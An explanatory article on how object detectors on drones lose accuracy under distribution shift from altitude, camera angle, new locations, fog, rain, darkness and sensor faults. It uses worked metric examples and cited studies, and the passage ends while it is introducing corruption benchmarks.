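# Object detection on drones: how it fails in changed conditions, and how its reliability is tested and assured

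## What does an object detector on a drone do, and what is distribution shift?

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Drones, also called unmanned aerial vehicles or UAVs, use detectors to count traffic, search for missing people, follow vehicles, avoid other aircraft and choose a place to land. The model learns to recognise objects from thousands of images in which people have drawn the correct boxes, and training adjusts it until its output matches theirs. It works well on images that resemble the training images, but a detector trained on clear daylight pictures of a few cities may do much worse in fog, at dusk or over fields. Such a difference between the training data and the data the detector receives in use is called distribution shift.

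### From camera to flight controller

When a drone at 80 metres captures a video frame, software first shrinks the frame to the size the detection model accepts. In *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, Ye and Kyrkou (2026) resized every image in their experiments to 640 by 640 pixels, although one of their datasets has frames of up to 3840 by 2160. A car 60 pixels long in the largest frames shrinks to 10, so much of its detail is lost before detection begins. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles preserves that detail, but each tile requires another pass through the model. Ye and Kyrkou cite accuracy gains of up to 14.5% from a tiling method called SAHI.

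A detector has a "backbone" network that turns pixels into maps of visual features, a "neck" that merges maps of different resolutions so that the detector can find both large and small objects, and a "head" that produces boxes, labels and scores. The raw output usually contains many low-scoring boxes, so software discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold that the engineers choose. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame and gives each object an identity, which lets it keep track of a car even if the detector misses the car for a frame or two.

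The detector's results then go to a person, to the flight controller (the computer that steers the aircraft), or to both. In the field trial in *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025), the detector ran aboard the drone on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer, and a video link sent its results to a ground station. An operator there can look at a doubtful box and ignore it. When the boxes go directly to the flight controller, a false box can make the drone swerve unnecessarily, and a missing box can mean that it fails to avoid an obstacle.

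The consequences of an error therefore depend on how the detector is used. In mission uses, such as counting vehicles or searching for people, the drone stays safe whatever the detector returns. A traffic analyst can correct a vehicle count for a miss rate of 5% if the rate is steady and known. A rescue team has no such correction for a person it failed to find, and will generally accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. In safety uses, the aircraft or people near it depend on the output. These uses include obstacle avoidance, choosing a landing site, and detect and avoid (DAA), the function by which a drone detects other aircraft and keeps clear of them. The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2024), has published guidance on machine learning and partially applied it to use cases that include a camera-based landing aid. In DAA the dangerous error is usually a miss, while for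 a detector of safe landing sites it is a false detection, i.e. a box around unsafe ground.

### Scoring a detector

An evaluator compares the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Under the common rule, a detector's box is a true positive if its label is right and its IoU with a still-unmatched hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is a false positive. A hand-drawn box that remains unmatched is a missed detection, or false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and the miss rate is one minus recall.

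The IoU rule penalizes small position errors more heavily when the object is small. If a predicted box of 10 by 10 pixels is 4 pixels to the side of a true box of the same size, the two share 60 of the 140 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.43. The evaluator records a false positive and a missed detection, though a rescuer looking at the screen would have found the person. For boxes 100 pixels square, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.92.

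Suppose a field has ten people in it and the detector returns ten boxes. Eight of the boxes are correct, and two people have no box. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, with invented scores for clear air and for haze.

| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far | Score, clear air | Score, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
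| 3 | yes | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 4 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 5 | no | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 6 | yes | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | yes | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 8 | yes | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 9 | no | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 10 | yes | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each person found adds a strip 0.1 wide and as high as the precision at that point, and the eight strips add up to about 0.74. Evaluation software often smooths the curve first, which changes the result here by less than 0.01. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. mAP@0.5 counts a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

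In clear air, eight boxes pass the threshold of 0.5. The detector finds seven of the ten people, misses three and raises one false alarm. In the haze column, every score is lower but the order is the same. AP depends only on the order, so it stays at 0.74, but only four boxes pass the threshold and the detector misses six people, twice as many as before. Real haze would normally change the order too and lower AP, but the miss rate still can't be calculated from AP. Anyone who needs it has to measure recall at the threshold used in flight.

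Averaging over classes also hides how much accuracy varies between them. VisDrone, a widely used benchmark of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, has ten classes. The best detector in Ye and Kyrkou's results on it, YOLOv26m, has an mAP@0.5 of 47.8 out of 100. (Their text ranks YOLOv11m first, at 46.3, but their table has YOLOv26m ahead.) Its average precision is 84.3 for cars, 42.8 for the class "person" and 21.3 for bicycles. Under the stricter mAP@0.5:0.95, the same model scores 29.4, a drop that reflects loosely fitting boxes more than missed objects.

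A drone films many frames of the same scene, so even a correct miss rate per image differs from the chance of missing a person altogether. Neighbouring frames share the same haze, viewing angle and background, so a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If misses were independent, a 30% miss rate would produce ten misses in a row about six times in a million, but the real chance is higher.

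### Detector families and what a drone can carry

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and refine its box. One-stage detectors produce boxes and labels in a single pass, and the best known are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR and RT-DETR use self-attention, a computation that relates every part of the image to every other, so context from elsewhere in the image can help identify a half-hidden vehicle.

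Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation via Video Diffusion*, attribute the move on drones from two-stage to one-stage models to the need for efficient onboard processing, and credit the DETR models with a good balance of speed and accuracy. But Ye and Kyrkou found RT-DETR slower and less accurate than YOLOv26m on traffic images taken over Cyprus from 150 to 250 metres. RT-DETR took 85.7 milliseconds per image and reached an mAP@0.5 of 89.4, against 5.3 milliseconds and 95.7 for YOLOv26m. They tested one version of RT-DETR on one dataset, so their result doesn't settle how well DETR models in general balance speed and accuracy.

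A detector's speed on a server is a poor guide to its speed on a drone. The drone's computer draws on the same battery that powers flight, and the computer and its cooling add weight. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) gives power ranges of 7 to 15 watts for the small Jetson Orin Nano and 15 to 60 watts for the larger AGX Orin. Its experiments used only small and medium models, partly to protect flight time. Ye and Kyrkou ran three sizes of YOLOv11 on a Jetson Orin NX under different power limits. The medium model took 5.2 milliseconds per image in their main benchmark but 86.6 milliseconds on the Jetson at 10 watts, or 11.5 frames a second. At 40 watts it reached 29.5 frames a second. The smallest model, YOLOv11n, ran at 43.7 frames a second at 10 watts, but its mAP@0.5 on VisDrone was 37.6, compared with 46.3 for the medium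 model.

A speed of 11.5 frames a second is below the minimum of 20 that *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) gives as usually cited for flight below 30 km/h. The medium YOLOv11 meets that minimum only at 40 watts, while LAF-YOLOv10 reached 24.3 frames a second on an Orin Nano drawing 11.4 watts. Software also affects speed, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. The LAF-YOLOv10 benchmark used Nvidia's TensorRT, which optimises a model for the chip, while Ye and Kyrkou ran their models in PyTorch.

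Frame rate also doesn't measure the delay between an event and the arrival of its image. In the flight test of *FlyPose* (2026), a system that detects people from the air and estimates their posture, frames became available for processing about 300 milliseconds after the event, and the models then needed about 20 more. A drone at 30 km/h covers about 2.7 metres in those 320 milliseconds. The camera delay was this long even though the test aircraft had a maximum take-off weight of 35 kilograms, far more than most camera drones.

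### Three kinds of distribution shift

Many detectors start from models trained on ground-level photographs, so using them on a drone is itself a distribution shift. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, report that the accuracy of Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector, is 50% lower on VisDrone than on the ground-level benchmarks COCO and Pascal VOC. They attribute the drop to altitude and camera characteristics. Some of it probably comes from the difficulty of the task rather than the shift, because tiny, crowded objects are hard to detect even for a model trained on them, as the VisDrone scores above suggest.

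Statisticians sort shifts by what changes. The training data come from a joint distribution of the image, X, and the correct answer, Y. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) distinguishes three main ways the data in use can depart from that distribution. The scheme comes from classification, where Y is a single label. It fits detection less closely, because there Y is a list of boxes.

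In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Fog is the standard drone example. A car in light fog has less contrast and softer edges, but the correct label is still "car". Corruption benchmarks imitate this kind of shift by adding synthetic fog, noise or blur to clean images. Dense fog does not always fit the definition, because a uniformly grey frame that meant "empty road" in the training data may now hide a lorry, in which case P(Y|X) has also changed.

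In prior probability shift, or label shift, the mix of classes, P(Y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. A drone that moves from a city to farmland, for example, films fewer pedestrians and more tractors. This can sharply reduce precision even if the detector handles each object as well as before. Suppose it finds 70% of people and raises one false alarm in every ten images. Over a city with 20 people in each image, a hundred images yield 1,400 correct boxes and 10 false ones, a precision above 99%. Over farmland with one person in every hundred images, the same number of images yields on average 0.7 correct boxes and 10 false ones. Precision falls below 7%, so the city figure would mislead a search team working there.

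Real flights rarely involve only one kind of shift. Flying over farmland, for example, changes both the backgrounds and the mix of classes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes a "mixed" covariate shift, in which both the inputs and the class proportions change.

Concept shift is a change in what a label means, so the correct answer for the same image changes. The meaning of "safe landing site" can change in this way. A frozen pond may be safe for a 1 kg drone but not for a 35 kg one, and one operator may allow landing on a flat roof that another forbids, even if the images are identical. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls this the hardest type of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between images and labels. More pictures of ponds would not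 help, because someone has to decide what "safe" means for the new aircraft and relabel the data.

### The operational design domain

Since no training set covers everything, engineers state the conditions in which a model is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from self-driving cars, where engineers usually build an ODD from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining it for aircraft through the data instead. EASA similarly defines it as a set of operating parameters, each with the "range and distribution" within which the model is designed to operate. For a search drone, the parameters might be altitude from 30 to 100 metres, daylight, visibility above two kilometres and open farmland.

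Flying this drone at 150 metres, or at night, takes it outside its ODD. EASA calls data an outlier if at least one parameter is out of range. The drone can detect this with an altimeter or a clock and respond by following a simple rule, such as descending or returning home.

A shift inside the ODD is harder to notice. Suppose the developers collected most of their images around noon at 40 metres, and the operator flies mostly in early morning light at 95 metres. Every parameter is within its range, and no rule forbids the flight. But the long shadows and small figures that were rare in training now fill nearly every frame, so the accuracy measured on the developers' test set no longer describes the drone's performance. Read strictly, EASA's wording covers this case too, because the conditions no longer match the distribution even though they stay within the ranges. A single instrument reading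 can show that a parameter is out of range, but a change in distribution shows up only over many flights, and only if someone records the conditions and compares them with the training data.

EASA also uses the term "novelty" for data that falls within every range stated in the ODD but would have fallen outside it if the developers had included a parameter they left out. Snow on the ground would be a novelty for this drone when the altitude, light, visibility and farmland are all as specified, because the ODD has no entry for ground cover.

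## Why does accuracy fall in a new place, at a new altitude or from a new camera angle?

When a drone climbs, every object on the ground covers fewer pixels. An object W metres wide at a range of R metres appears about fW/R pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 2000, a person 0.5 metres wide is 10 pixels wide at 100 metres and 5 pixels wide at 200 metres. Shrinking the frame before detection reduces f in proportion, so if the frame is shrunk from 3840 pixels wide to 640, the person at 100 metres is less than 2 pixels wide.

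Because f depends on the lens and the sensor, switching to a camera with half the focal length shrinks objects in the image as much as doubling the range does. A dataset's altitude is therefore a poor guide to the size of its objects in pixels. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) used the search-and-rescue datasets HERIDAL, shot from high altitude, and SARD, shot from lower altitude. In both, most people have bounding boxes with areas between 32² and 96² pixels, because the difference in frame size offsets the difference in altitude. HERIDAL frames measure 4000 by 3000 pixels, while the copies of SARD frames measure only 640 by 640.

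Few developers publish their detectors' accuracy across a range of object sizes. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) describes search flights whose planning required such figures. Existing person detectors often lacked them over wide ranges of height and ground resolution, so the researchers trained their detector further on images from their own flights.

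### How a detector loses small objects

The backbone of a detector reduces resolution as it extracts features. A typical YOLO model predicts boxes from feature maps whose square cells are 8, 16 or 32 input pixels wide. A person 10 pixels square is about the size of one cell in the finest map but covers only a tenth of a cell in the coarsest, where the rest of the signal comes from background such as grass or gravel. Some drone detectors add a map with 4-pixel cells, which requires more computation on every frame.

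Scoring also adds to the drop in accuracy, because an error of a given number of pixels lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5, a 10-pixel box has to be right to within 2 pixels.

Both effects probably contribute to the drop in accuracy at higher altitudes that Wu, Suresh and colleagues (2019) report in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. They trained Faster R-CNN on UAVDT, a benchmark of drone videos of vehicles, with each frame labeled as low, medium or high altitude. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the detector's average precision was 68.1 at low altitude, 49.7 at medium and 18.7 at high.

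Accuracy can also fall when a drone flies too low. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on simulated top-down scenes from heights of 5 to 150 metres. Accuracy at judging whether an object was present generally fell with height, but it peaked at 10 metres for cars and 15 metres for trucks and buses, probably because a truck seen from 5 metres doesn't fit in the frame. Accuracy for bicycles and motorcycles was highest at 5 metres, the lowest height tested.

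### Camera angle, crowding and occlusion

A camera pointing straight down from 100 metres, with a focal length of 2000 pixels, shows a standing person as a head and shoulders about 10 by 6 pixels in size. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizon from the same height, a person at the centre of the image is 200 metres away, because the range is the height divided by the sine of that angle. The person is now 5 pixels wide but about 15 tall, since the image shows the body from the side. A detector that learned to recognise people by their upright outline can use little of what it learned in the overhead view.

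*Drone LAMS* (2020) tested RetinaFace, a face detector trained on the general face dataset WIDER FACE. For faces turned neither left nor right, average precision dropped as the pitch angle or the distance grew. Overhead views also produce false detections. From above, dumpsters and cars are both rectangles of similar proportions, and in *DroneFINE* (2026) a baseline detector labelled dumpsters in VisDrone images as cars. The paper attributes this to a concept of "car" that the model had learned before it was trained on aerial images.

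On UAVDT, Wu and colleagues' baseline scored 68.0 on side views, 53.3 on front views and 27.1 on views from directly above. The whole difference can't be attributed to angle. The same detector scored higher on night images (52.1) than on day images (45.6). Darkness doesn't help an ordinary camera, so the subsets must also differ in other ways, such as height, place or traffic.

Crowds can also make a detector miss objects at a later step, when it removes duplicate boxes. Many detectors propose several boxes for one object, and a routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. *AD-Det* (2025), a detector for drone images, sets the limit at an overlap (IoU) of 0.5. If two people are side by side in a crowd, each in a 10-pixel box with centres 3 pixels apart, their boxes have an IoU of 0.54. The routine therefore deletes one as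 a duplicate, even if the network found both people.

Occlusion also depends on camera angle. Parked cars hide one another when viewed obliquely, while tree cover is the main obstacle from overhead. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) names occlusion and low target resolution as the conditions that substantially degrade the person detectors aboard small search drones. These conditions often occur together, and a half-hidden person at 100 metres may have only a few visible pixels.

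### Harder images or unfamiliar images?

A detector can score badly on a new dataset because the images are hard for any detector, or because they differ from its training images. More training data from the new conditions can fix only the second problem. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues attributes Cascade R-CNN's 50% lower accuracy on VisDrone than on COCO to domain shift (another name for distribution shift). But that Cascade R-CNN was very probably trained on VisDrone images. The survey's source is the VisDrone challenge, where entrants have VisDrone training images, and a detector trained only on COCO could not compete on all ten VisDrone classes because COCO has no class for vans or tricycles. In that case the 50% does not measure shift, and mostly reflects how hard VisDrone is and how few training images it has (6,471, against more than 100,000 in COCO).

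Separating the causes takes three scores. Suppose a detector trained on dataset A has an average precision of 60 on A's test images and 30 on B's. A second detector of the same design, trained on B, scores 40 on B's test images. Of the 30 points lost, 20 are due to difficulty, because even a detector trained for those images loses them, and 10 are due to shift:

AP(A→A) − AP(A→B) = [AP(A→A) − AP(B→B)] + [AP(B→B) − AP(A→B)]

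Here A→B means "trained on A, tested on B". The split is confounded unless the two training sets are similar in size and their annotators drew boxes by the same rules.

A controlled test of camera angle can follow the same plan. *UAV-OVO* (2026), a benchmark for recognising human actions in drone video, trains models on shallow camera angles and tests them on both shallow and steep ones. It uses the same action labels throughout and leaves out a band of intermediate angles. Adding a score from a model trained on steep views would show how much of any loss comes from the change in angle between training and testing.

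*Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (Chen, Bin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATR-UMOD, a benchmark on which most existing methods do poorly. It covers altitudes from 80 to 300 metres, where its predecessor DroneVehicle used only 80, 100 and 120. It also has 11 classes instead of 5, and its test scenes do not overlap with its training scenes. Because the benchmark combines these changes, any of them could be the reason for the poor results.

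*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measures how a shift away from the training data affects detection, although its cameras look for drones rather than fly on them. The study trained YOLOv8l on one thermal dataset at a time and tested each model on all of them. On the CST dataset, the false discovery rate (the share of returned boxes that are wrong) was 3% for the model trained on CST and up to 76% for models trained on other datasets. All the models were tested on the same images, so image difficulty can't explain the rise. Some of the cross-dataset loss at strict IoU thresholds came from differences in how each dataset's annotators drew boxes, which wouldn't matter to a pilot.

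### One walker at four heights

A small field test in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) shows the effects of resolution and training data in the same footage. A drone with a downward-pointing 4K camera filmed a person walking on a trail from four heights. The researchers ran YOLO11n, a small detector, with two sets of weights: one trained on HERIDAL and the standard set trained on COCO. The table gives the share of samples in which one of the detector's 16 highest-scoring boxes marked the walker.

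| Height (samples) | HERIDAL weights, frame shrunk to 640 pixels | HERIDAL weights, frame shrunk to 1280 pixels | HERIDAL weights, full-resolution tiles | COCO weights, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m (109) | 1.8% | 89.0% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
| 89.2 m (8) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 60.3 m (26) | 23.1% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 17.9% |
| 9.3 m (52) | 69.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% | 88.5% |

At 117.5 metres, cutting the frame into tiles instead of shrinking it raised the share from 1.8% to 91.7% with the same weights, so shrinking the frame caused that failure by discarding pixels. Tiling took 24 passes through the network per frame. On the same footage, the COCO weights reached 15.6% at best, so training data mattered too.

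At 9.3 metres the order is reversed. The COCO weights found the walker, who is large and clear at this height, in 88.5% of samples, while the HERIDAL weights with full-resolution tiles found them in only 3.8%. The HERIDAL training images contain no people that large. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels raised the HERIDAL weights' detection rate to 69.2%, probably because it made the walker small enough to resemble the people in those images. An operator who descends for a closer look could therefore lose a person that the detector had found from higher up.

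Geometry doesn't explain every result. The HERIDAL weights did worse at 60 metres than at 117 metres with tiles, although the walker spanned about twice as many pixels at the lower height. The test had only one walker, one site and 26 samples at that height, so anything that differed between the clips could be the cause.

The walker also wore red on bright gravel. On a second day the researchers filmed a person keeping still in ordinary clothes. The person lay in the open at 117 metres, sat by a tree at 90 and was half under the canopy at 60. With its best setting, YOLO11n included the person in its top 16 boxes in at most 7.5% of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, that rose to as much as 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60. Clothing, pose, height and cover changed together across these clips, so the test can't show which mattered most, but a missing hiker is more likely to resemble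 the still person in ordinary clothes than the walker in red.

### New places and their backgrounds

A detector learns what the background looks like as well as the objects, and each new place has its own rocks, bushes and shadows. Venkat and Anjali inferred from frame numbers that HIT-UAV, a thermal dataset, comes from 39 recordings, and every one of them has frames in both the published training set and the test set. When they held out whole recordings for testing, the recall of their own small detector dropped from 32.7% to 12.3%. They call this comparison exploratory because they had tuned part of the detector on frames that later served as test data.

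New backgrounds also produce false alarms. On HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's confidence threshold to give 0.5 false alarms per frame at one location, then tested it at unseen locations. It raised 0.87 per frame in one run and 1.70 in an earlier one. At two frames a second, even the lower rate produces over a hundred false boxes a minute, though many of them may come from a single rock. Both researchers work for Numberz.ai, which funded the study, but YOLO11n had five times the recall of the company's own detector on thermal images.

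In a real search, false alarms can overwhelm the operator. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) describe the search for a hiker who went missing in Nara, Japan, in April 2023. Their detector had 84.0% recall and 78.6% precision on the HERIDAL dataset, but on 18,759 frames from the search it commonly mistook rocks and tree limbs for people, and it missed members of the search team. Venkat and Anjali note that it produced no useful lead. The search differed from HERIDAL in terrain, and it also included oblique flights below the treeline.

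Studies of aerial photographs measure regional shift more cleanly than studies of drone images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tested vehicle detectors on UGRC, a dataset from Utah. The best method that adapted to Utah without Utah labels reached an average precision of about 55 when its labelled training data came from New Zealand, and about 43 when the data came from DOTA, a mixed collection of overhead images. The paper's own method, which adds weak labels, reached about 75 with either training set. Since a detector can score 75 on these images, shift accounts for at least 20 of the points lost by the methods without Utah labels.

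Adding more images from the same few places may not help much. CDrone, a drone-view dataset for locating vehicles in three dimensions, has 37,800 images but few camera locations, and *MonoCT* (2025) says this is why models trained on it generalise poorly to new locations. Using unlabelled images from the test locations to adapt the model, a method called domain adaptation, improved accuracy there by 53%.

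A class that is rare in the training data can also be common in a new place. Trucks and buses make up less than 5% of the boxes in UAVDT, and AD-Det treats every VisDrone class except cars and the two classes of people as rare. A detector trained on either set has learned from relatively few trucks, but trucks could be most of the traffic at a freight depot. Researchers often merge UAVDT's three classes into a single "vehicle" class, as Wu and colleagues did, so a high score may hide poor detection of buses.

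### An early attempt to ignore altitude and angle

Wu and colleagues tried to make a detector's features independent of altitude, camera angle and weather. They added a second network that predicts these conditions from the detector's features. They trained this network to minimise its prediction error, L_N, and the detector's feature layers to minimise L_O − γL_N, where L_O is the detection error and γ sets the balance between the two. This objective favours features that reveal little about the conditions but still support detection. Maximising L_N directly made training unstable, so in practice they trained the feature layers to keep the second network's predictions close to uniform.

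Training a detector to suppress the effects of altitude and other conditions on its features raised overall average precision on UAVDT from 45.6 to 47.9. Precision rose from 18.7 to 20.6 at high altitude and from 68.1 to 74.8 at low altitude, so the gap widened. Suppressing altitude alone lowered the high-altitude score to 15.7. The training should have narrowed the gap if high-altitude results were poor mainly because the views were unfamiliar. The wider gap fits better with a shortage of pixels, which no change to the features can restore, though a stronger method might have recovered more.

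They also moved a detector from UAVDT to VisDrone, but retrained its final layers on VisDrone first. The plain version scored 75.3 on vehicles, against 76.8 for a detector trained on VisDrone from the start. They interpret this as a substantial mismatch between the datasets, but the gap is only 1.5 points. Because the detector had been retrained, the result also doesn't show how it would have performed on its first flight over VisDrone's cities. *UAV-DETR* (2025) likewise supports its claim of generalising across datasets by training its network on a second dataset, of litter, which shows that the design can learn a second task.

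Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever class a user names in text, so they can be tested on a new dataset without retraining. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* tested one such model, YOLO-World, on SIMD, a remote-sensing dataset it had never seen. The version trained on drone images did better than the version trained on general-purpose images, with an mAP of 11.2 against 8.9, but neither would be much use to an operator.

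### The Air Force target recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which an experimental target recogniser failed after a change of sensor and angle. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from nearly overhead, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence stayed at about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

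The story comes from his remarks at an event, with no published data, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it doesn't prove that the angle alone caused the collapse. But it shows a different danger from the haze example in the previous section, where falling confidence scores made detections disappear. Here the scores stayed high on wrong answers, so raising the confidence threshold would have removed few of them. A drone's flight computer can read its camera's angle, so it could reject detections in near-vertical images if the detector was trained on oblique ones, whatever their scores.

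## What do weather, darkness and sensor faults do to a detector?

A car can look different from one drone image to the next even when its distance and angle from the drone stay the same. Fog and rain change the light on its way to the camera, drops and dirt change it at the lens, and the sensor and compression software add errors. Most of these changes are covariate shifts, meaning that the pixels change but the correct label doesn't. Many also destroy information, as a shortage of pixels does at high altitude, so training can recover only part of the lost accuracy.

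### Fog and haze

Fog droplets scatter some of a car's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight into it. The standard model of both effects is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. t falls as the distance d or the scattering coefficient β increases, and β is higher in denser fog.

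On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a car might have a brightness of 0.6, the road 0.3 and the fog 0.8. In the densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images that *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) uses, β is 0.02 per metre. At 100 metres, t is then exp(−2), or 0.135. The camera records the car at 0.6 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.865 = 0.77 and the road at 0.73. The fog has cut the difference between them from 0.30 to 0.04, or from 76 to 10 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

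Because t falls exponentially with distance, camera angle matters more in fog than in clear air. If the drone stays at 100 metres but points its camera 30 degrees below the horizon, the car at the centre of the image is 200 metres away, so t is 0.018 and the car and the road differ by little more than one step. If the drone descends to 50 metres and looks straight down, t rises to 0.37.

The objects that fog fades most are also the smallest in the image. In *HazyDet*, a benchmark of vehicles in hazy drone images, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a strong inverse relation between an object's estimated distance and the area of its box. The equation also assumes uniform fog, but real fog often lies in layers or patches, so it may hide one part of a field from a drone and leave the rest clear.

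### Rain, snow and dirt

A raindrop 2 millimetres across falls at about 6.5 metres per second. In a 1/50-second exposure it moves 13 centimetres and appears as a faint streak. Five metres from a camera with a focal length of 2000 pixels, the streak is about 50 pixels long and 1 pixel wide, and it can cross several small objects. Drops too distant to see individually scatter light much as fog does.

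A drop on the lens bends light from across the scene into a blurred patch that stays in the same part of the image. The patch can hide a car for so long that a tracker loses it. *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection* (2024), a study from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM) in Saudi Arabia, excludes drops and dirt on the lens from its tests on the grounds that wipers could easily remove them. But few small drones have a lens wiper, and the operator can't reach the lens in flight.

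Snowflakes are larger and slower than raindrops, so they show up as white blobs, and one close to the lens can hide a whole person. Fallen snow changes the background and covers car roofs, which are most of what an overhead camera captures of a car.

Dust in the air acts like brownish fog. A drone's own downwash lifts dust from dry ground during landing, just when a landing-site detector needs a clear view. Dirt on the lens is far out of focus, so it dims or blurs a patch of the image.

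### Darkness, blur, glare and compression

A camera sensor counts photons, and the count varies randomly by about its own square root. In daylight a pixel might collect 10,000 photons with a random variation (noise) of 100. If a person is 5% brighter than the grass, the difference is 500 photons, five times the noise. At dusk the same pixel might collect 100 photons with noise of 10, and the difference is only 5 photons, half the noise. A detector can reduce the noise by averaging over the many pixels of a large object, but a small object has few pixels to average. The sensor's electronics add more noise, and raising the gain (the camera's ISO setting) amplifies the noise along with the signal.

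A longer exposure collects more light but adds motion blur. If vibration or a gust turns the camera at 10 degrees per second, the image moves at about 350 pixels per second for a focal length of 2000 pixels. An exposure of a thousandth of a second then smears the image by a third of a pixel, and an exposure of a twentieth of a second smears it by 17 pixels. A 17-pixel smear leaves a person 5 pixels wide with less than a third of their contrast with the background. Forward flight at 10 metres per second and a height of 100 metres adds less blur, because the ground moves through the image at 200 pixels per second. A gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies the camera, removes most slow rotation but not all vibration.

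When the sun or its reflection from water enters the frame, glare drives the pixels there to their maximum value, and any difference between object and background disappears. Light scattered inside the lens also lowers contrast elsewhere in the image, and automatic exposure may darken the whole image to compensate for the glare.

Compression matters most when the drone sends video to a detector on the ground. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block. A person 10 pixels wide is only slightly wider than one block, so the discarded detail may include most of what distinguishes them from a bush.

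### Misses, false detections and confidence

Low contrast mainly lowers confidence scores, and a detection whose score falls below the threshold becomes a miss. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) added clouds to overhead images and mapped how strongly a detector called RoI Transformer responded to each area. The detector's response weakened where clouds covered objects, more for small vehicles than for planes. It grew stronger where clouds covered background, which produced false detections. Results in cloud-free areas were almost unchanged.

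Fog can also cause both missed objects and false boxes. Feng and colleagues show examples in which their own detector missed small or partly hidden vehicles in fog, and others in which fog distorted the scene's features enough to produce false boxes. In an example with synthetic snow, all the detectors that He and colleagues tested missed objects and returned false boxes.

Glare appears to cause false detections. Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024), in *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, tested detectors used to find other aircraft from the air. In their example images, YOLOv5 returned false boxes in intense light and missed an aircraft under cloud with mild rain.

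The type of error also depends on the detector. In the KFUPM study, three YOLO models still found some drones in synthetic rain, but with lower confidence. In the study's examples of failures, the YOLO models and RetinaNet missed drones, while Faster R-CNN missed none but returned many false boxes. Different confidence thresholds could produce the same pattern, since a detector with a lower threshold misses fewer drones but returns more false boxes.

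All of this evidence comes from selected images. The studies' main results are average precision scores, which fall whether a detector misses more objects or ranks more false boxes above true ones.

### How a corruption benchmark works

Researchers build a corruption benchmark by taking a test set with hand-drawn boxes around the objects and running every image through functions that imitate fog, noise, blur and other damage, each at several severities. Most corruptions don't move the objects, so the original boxes remain usable. The researchers then test a detector trained only on clean images.

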